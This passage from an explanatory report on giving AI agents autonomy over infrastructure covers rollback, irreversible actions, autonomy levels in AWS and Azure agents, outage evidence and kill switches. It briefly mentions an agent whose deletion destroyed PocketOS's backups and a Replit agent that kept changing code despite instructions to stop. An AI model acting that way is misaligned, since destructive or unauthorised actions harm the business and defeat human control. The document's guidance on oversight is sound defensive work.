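|---|---|---|
| One plan, no retry | 2 | 15.4% |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 23.1% |
| Undo and retry | 9 | 69.2% |

The test had only 13 problems, but the difference between solving three and solving nine is large. The best competing agent solved 46.2%. On the ITBench benchmark, Stratus solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. That result is less convincing because Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when Stratus restarted the affected programs. A wrong setting in a real configuration file would remain after a restart.

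The guarantee also requires that the undo be exact and that only one agent make changes at a time. If an engineer corrects a setting while Stratus is working, the undo could replace the correction with the old value. Li and colleagues propose locking only the resources that an operation affects, so that other agents and engineers can continue unrelated work. The severity score is another weak point, since Stratus would keep a change that deleted old orders if the deletion triggered no alert.

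Later research looks at what the agent remembers after an undo. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its environment together but keeps notes on failed attempts, which could help the agent avoid repeating them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. By the model's assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, while in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs involved answering questions, so the proportions may differ for infrastructure.

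Few of these methods are backed by evidence from companies' live systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for practices such as reversing agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Actions that have no undo

Some effects remain even after a perfect restoration of the system, so the team has to act beforehand.

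| Action | What remains afterwards | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The customer has already read it | Send it to a test address first |
| Charging a card | A refund is a second payment, and both appear on the statement | Give each charge a number that the agent can't change |
| Deleting data permanently | Nothing, unless there is a backup | Move the data to separate storage and delete it later |
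| Restarting a service | Requests in progress may have failed | Restart one copy at a time |
| Writing a password to a shared log | Someone may have copied it | Remove secrets before the log is saved |

An agent rolled back to an earlier point may lose its record of a payment it has already made and make the payment again. Ordinary programs avoid this by sending the same charge number with each attempt, so the payment company can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may write the second request differently, so a number calculated from the request's text may not match. The harness should assign the number and keep it outside the state that a rollback restores.

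Stratus refuses any action that has no undo or converts it into one that does, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a score instead. Its system, GuardedAct, gives each kind of action a reversibility r between 0 and 1, such as 0.90 for restoring a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. It combines r with the action's blast radius B, where B_max is the largest blast radius among the possible actions:

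confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

An action runs automatically if its score is at least 0.6, and otherwise a person reviews it. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10, so a person reviews it. A restart with a fifth of that blast radius scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and runs automatically.

The formula is reasonable for restarts but risky for deletions, because it lets a small blast radius compensate for permanent damage. An action that can't be undone has r = 0, yet it would score 0.7 and run automatically if its blast radius were 30% of the largest. A team that uses the formula should add a separate rule that always sends permanent deletions to a person.

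### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup can recover deleted data only if it survives the deletion, and PocketOS's listed backups disappeared along with its disk. The shop should keep a copy in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access. The program that makes the copies needs permission to add new ones but not to delete or overwrite old ones. Some storage services can also block all deletions, including an administrator's, for a fixed period such as 30 days.

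The time between backups determines how much data a shop can lose. If it copies its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., it loses 14 hours of orders. If the shop also saves the database's log of changes to a separate account every five minutes, it loses about five minutes of orders.

If an agent has corrupted 200 orders, an engineer can restore the backup as a second database and copy only the correct versions of those orders into production. Restoring the whole production database would also erase orders placed after the backup was made.

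The team also needs to practise rolling back changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses agents that modify themselves, recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and identifying irreversible effects in advance. For the shop, this could mean restoring the latest backup in an isolated copy of the system once a month, counting the orders and recording how long the restoration takes. If it takes four hours, the owner should know that before the busy spring season.

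## Deciding how much to let agents do unattended

If the garden shop's worker stops at 3 a.m., an agent can restart it immediately or wake the on-call engineer and wait for an answer. The agent's permissions determine whether it can restart the worker, and its level of autonomy determines whether it has to ask first. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its documentation for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults on the company's cloud.

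### Four levels, and where current products fit

The table compares Microsoft's agent with DevOps Agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

| Level | What an agent does about late emails | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reports that the worker ran out of memory | Investigation | ReadOnly mode |
| Propose | Also writes out a repair for an engineer to carry out | Mitigation plan | Part of Review mode |
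| Act after approval | Restarts the worker once an engineer agrees | Agent actions, since August 2026 | Review mode |
| Act alone within fixed limits | Restarts the worker and reports it afterwards | Not available for changes in August 2026 | Autonomous mode |

According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts an investigation automatically when an incident is detected, then proposes a plan. Since 25 August 2026 it can also make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this on a demonstration system and quotes AWS's rules. The customer gives the agent a role that limits what it can do. The role's standard permissions, which AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes as for "operator-approved mutations", exclude little besides accounts and identities. But an operator has to approve every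 change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources. The agent will not delete resources even if the operator approves.

In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent planned to restore the rule but couldn't, because that operation wasn't on AWS's supported list. In the second, it asked for approval and restored a missing network route, and the application recovered. Two tests can't establish a success rate, but the first shows that tight limits can also block useful repairs. In December 2026, AWS announced a successor, Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Teams that move to it should check whether the same approval rules apply.

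In Azure's Review mode, an agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send emails and post messages without approval unless the team adds its own checks.

Default settings can also give an agent more autonomy than a team expects. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed Review as the default for a new agent but Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and scheduled task. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan or task has none. The documentation recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that leaves a production plan on its default setting goes against Microsoft's advice. An earlier Microsoft announcement said that, by default, the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval, and a team that relies on this may not check the setting.

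In Autonomous mode, the fixed limits have to come mainly from permissions because, according to another Microsoft page, the agent can run any operation that Azure's command-line tool offers. If the agent lacks a permission, it asks to use a user's own access temporarily, and an engineer might agree out of habit.

### Choosing a level for each task

A team should choose a level for each task, because an agent that restarts workers safely may still be dangerous if it can access the backups. The table gives one way to choose: each of its four rows sets a maximum level, and the task gets the lowest of the four. This avoids the weakness in GuardedAct's formula, which let a small blast radius offset permanent damage. The thresholds are judgements that no study has tested.

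| | Act alone | Act after approval | Propose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | The team can undo it in minutes, or the effects soon pass | Undoing it takes hours, interrupts customers or leaves extra costs | Something is lost for good |
| **Blast radius** | One service, with little effect on customers | A service that customers are using | Several systems, or the backups |
| **Success test** | An automatic test reveals a failure within minutes | A person has to interpret the result | A failure may go unnoticed for weeks |
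| **Record on this task** | Enough clean runs, given what a failure would cost | Too few runs | No runs, or a harmful failure that nobody has explained |

**Restarting the worker** Nobody can undo a restart, but the effects soon pass. The queue keeps the waiting messages, and the worst likely result is that a customer gets the same email twice. The agent can see within minutes whether the queue is getting shorter. After 40 correct restarts, the agent could reasonably restart the worker without approval, within the earlier limits of two restarts an hour and none during the backup. Restarting the orders database would interrupt customers while they are paying, so the same command needs approval there.

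**Resizing the database** to add memory may require a restart that stops the whole shop for a few minutes, and undoing the change would require another. A test order shows that the database works, but someone has to watch the site during a busy hour to judge whether pages load faster. The shop might do this five times a year, too rarely to build a useful record. The agent can prepare the Terraform change and its plan, while an engineer approves the plan and chooses a quiet hour for the restart.

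**Deleting storage.** Once any grace period ends, the data are gone, and the volume may have held backups. The provider can confirm that the volume no longer exists, but the shop may not discover that it needed the data until the next tax return. The agent should therefore propose deletions but not carry them out, however good its record is.

The team can sometimes allow more autonomy by changing the task. Instead of deleting the volume, the agent could disconnect it after approval and label it for a person to delete in 60 days. An engineer could reconnect it in minutes, and any program that uses it daily would fail soon enough for someone to notice. The team would pay a little for the extra 60 days of storage, and it could still miss a program that runs once a year.

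### How little a clean record proves

If the agent has restarted the worker 100 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for sampling claims in a document. At that rate, it would fail about 30 times over the next 1,000 unattended runs. The table gives the upper limit for shorter and longer records.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% bound) |
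|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 7% failure rate is tolerable for restarting the worker, because a failure takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time and delays some emails. Collecting 100 clean runs of resizing the database would take 20 years and still wouldn't rule out a 3% chance of a failure that stops the shop.

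Microsoft advises teams to watch the agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous. Starting with review is sensible, but teams should count cases of each kind instead of weeks, because a month may bring 40 stopped workers and only one full disk. Consistent approval is also weak evidence that the proposals were right, especially if reviewers have approval fatigue.

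Supervision can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent proposes 100 restarts, an engineer rejects four as mistakes, and the other 96 go well. The log of completed actions shows no failures, but an unattended agent would have carried out those four too. The relevant failure rate for deciding on autonomy is therefore four in 100.

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new model, a different harness or an edited runbook can change the failure rate, so the team should record the versions of all three with every run and go back to requiring approval after a major change. Test copies of production systems can provide more runs sooner. MarketBeat reports that AWS has previewed a way to give agents isolated versions of a production database, with sensitive data hidden. An agent could practise a resize there 100 times, but those runs wouldn't show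 whether the resize interrupts customers, because no customers use the copy.

### What surveys of outages can tell a team

A team with a short record of its own may look for evidence from other companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in October that four in five organisations had suffered outages as a result of AI code. The figure comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, it surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software, and 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

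That is a weaker claim than the headline, because an incident can be much smaller than an outage, "linked to" doesn't mean "caused by", and one case in six months is enough for a yes. Suppose AI wrote a third of a company's code and that code was as reliable as the rest. If the company had four incidents caused by code, the chance that at least one involved AI code would be 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%. The survey's result therefore doesn't show whether AI code is less reliable than human code.

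Other vendors' surveys have similar problems. *The AI Coding Paradox*, a survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders commissioned by Qodo, which sells code-review tools, reports AI-related production incidents at 89% of organisations. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, advertises "78% more incidents" in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), but 78% is the share of respondents who reported more incidents, and the increase itself could be small.

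Velosa relays tracking data from Faros, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. In these data, heavy use of AI went with a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents and a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. Tracking data should be better evidence than opinions, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. The same data show a 16.2% rise in the merge rate, and if that means the number of merged pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%. The figures may cover different groups or periods.

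The best of this evidence is probably the 2025 survey by DORA, a research team at Google. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* says the survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, reports that DORA linked AI adoption to both higher delivery throughput and greater instability, which roughly means more changes that fail or need rework. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to find instability. But the result is a correlation based on what people said about their own teams.

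These studies cover AI in software development generally and don't isolate agents that change infrastructure, so a team can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will cause an outage.

### Blaming AI requires evidence

Several large outages in November 2026 show how difficult attribution can be. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one that had gone undetected for three months and one that had appeared the day before. The day after the Exchange outage, a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights.

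Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said the outages came from companies patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months, so AI could have contributed indirectly even if no agent touched the systems. Clayton's explanation is plausible, but the causes the organisations gave don't confirm it. A router can fail without a patch, and in Deutscher's report, Microsoft doesn't connect either bug to a patch.

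AI could contribute to an outage by making a change as an agent, which would call for narrower permissions; by writing faulty code, which would call for better code review; or by finding a flaw that people then patch too quickly, which would call for slower releases. Choosing between these remedies requires a record of which change caused the outage and who or what made it. Without that record, the timing of an outage is no reason to blame an agent.

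A fair comparison also needs the number of changes that caused no trouble. Suppose agents made 80 of the shop's last 100 changes and caused six incidents, while people made 20 and caused four. Agents caused most of the incidents, but their incident rate was 7.5%, compared with 20% for people. People's rate might be higher only because they kept the difficult changes for themselves.

### Whether engineers lose the ability to step in

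As agents take over more tasks, engineers get less practice at the work they will have to do when an agent fails. Automation takes the routine problems and leaves people with the unusual and ambiguous ones, which InfoQ (2026) calls the Leftover Principle. Suppose the shop's four engineers handle 60 incidents a year, or 15 each. If an agent resolves the 48 easiest, each engineer handles three of the 12 hardest.

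The concern is older than language models. A talk published by InfoQ quotes earlier work on the "ironies of automation", which warned that automated systems rely on the skills of people who once did the job by hand, and that later operators can't be expected to have those skills. SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, applies the same concern to junior engineers and distinguishes losing a skill from never developing it.

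Great Circle (2026) describes a more immediate loss. An engineer who repaired a service last week may notice today that one of its measurements looks odd, while an engineer who only read the agent's summary probably won't. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache gives a similar example. During an outage, engineers traditionally ask the person who wrote the broken code for help. The project's history still lists an author, but that person may have prompted an AI assistant and never learned how the code works.

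Google's *AI in SRE* takes the opposing view that agents for on-call work add to human expertise and help people manage complex systems. Some routine work also teaches very little. An engineer who repeatedly restarts the same worker process probably learns less than one who spends an hour finding out why it keeps running out of memory. PagerDuty, which sells alert-management software, says engineers will have fewer incidents to manage but will lose the easy practice that keeps them familiar with the system.

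No published study appears to have measured how on-call engineers' skills change after agents take over routine incidents. Average repair times alone can't show whether skills have changed. If the shop's 48 easy incidents took half an hour each and the 12 hard ones took four hours each, engineers averaged 72 minutes per incident before the agent arrived. Once the agent handled the easy ones, engineers would average four hours even if nobody had become slower. Timing engineers' repairs of comparable practice faults every six months would be a better measure.

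Which side is right depends largely on how a company uses the time it saves. In this example, the agent saves 24 hours of repair work a year. If the engineers spend some of that time practicing and finding the causes of recurring faults, they could become better prepared than before. If the company reduces the on-call team instead, the worry seems justified.

### Drills, records and a way to stop the agent

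AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends that operators talk through the emergency steps every quarter and carry out the manual procedures in a non-production system twice a year. In the shop's staging system, an engineer could switch off the agent, damage the database's DNS entry, and ask a colleague who didn't write the runbook to restore orders. The drill may show that only one person has the necessary password, or that the runbook refers to a server that no longer exists.

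Emergency runbooks should be stored outside the systems they are meant to restore. If the shop's wiki runs on the same servers as the web service, nobody can open the instructions when those servers fail. AWS recommends keeping runbooks in a separate, highly available location, with offline copies for on-call staff. Each runbook should include the access details, a main and a backup contact, the expected duration and the conditions for returning control to the agent. For the shop, a printed page or a copy on a phone would be enough, as long as it contains no plain-text passwords.

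A runbook also needs a clear trigger, so that nobody has to debate whether to take over. One of AWS's examples is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That suits an agent that handles hundreds of requests an hour, but the shop's agent may act only twice a night. A better trigger for it would be one failed repair, or one alert that goes five minutes without a response from the agent.

The team needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. At Replit, repeated instructions in capital letters failed to stop an agent from changing code. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines built a switch into the gateway that carries its agents' traffic, and that the switch can block an agent within seconds if evaluation scores cross a threshold. Such a switch works only if the agent has no other route to the systems, so the team should also be able to cancel the agent's credentials.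 Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave the system in a worse state than before, so the emergency runbook should explain how to find the unfinished change and either complete or reverse it. The team should also test the switch during a drill.

Every action should leave an entry in a log that the agent can add to but not edit. The entry should record the alert that started the run, the evidence the agent used, the exact command and target, the credential, the approver if there was one, and the result. If it also records the model and harness versions, the team can use the log to decide how much autonomy to give the agent. An engineer who takes over at 3 a.m. can also use the log to see what the agent has already tried.

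Each unattended task should have a named owner who reads these entries, receives the agent's failure reports and can lower its level of autonomy without waiting for a meeting. After an incident, the owner should find out whether the agent made the harmful change, proposed it or had nothing to do with it. If the agent was involved, it should need approval for that task until the team has fixed the cause and tested the fix. The review should also cover how people responded. If they needed 40 minutes to find the right log because the agent normally does that, they should practice finding it in the next drill.
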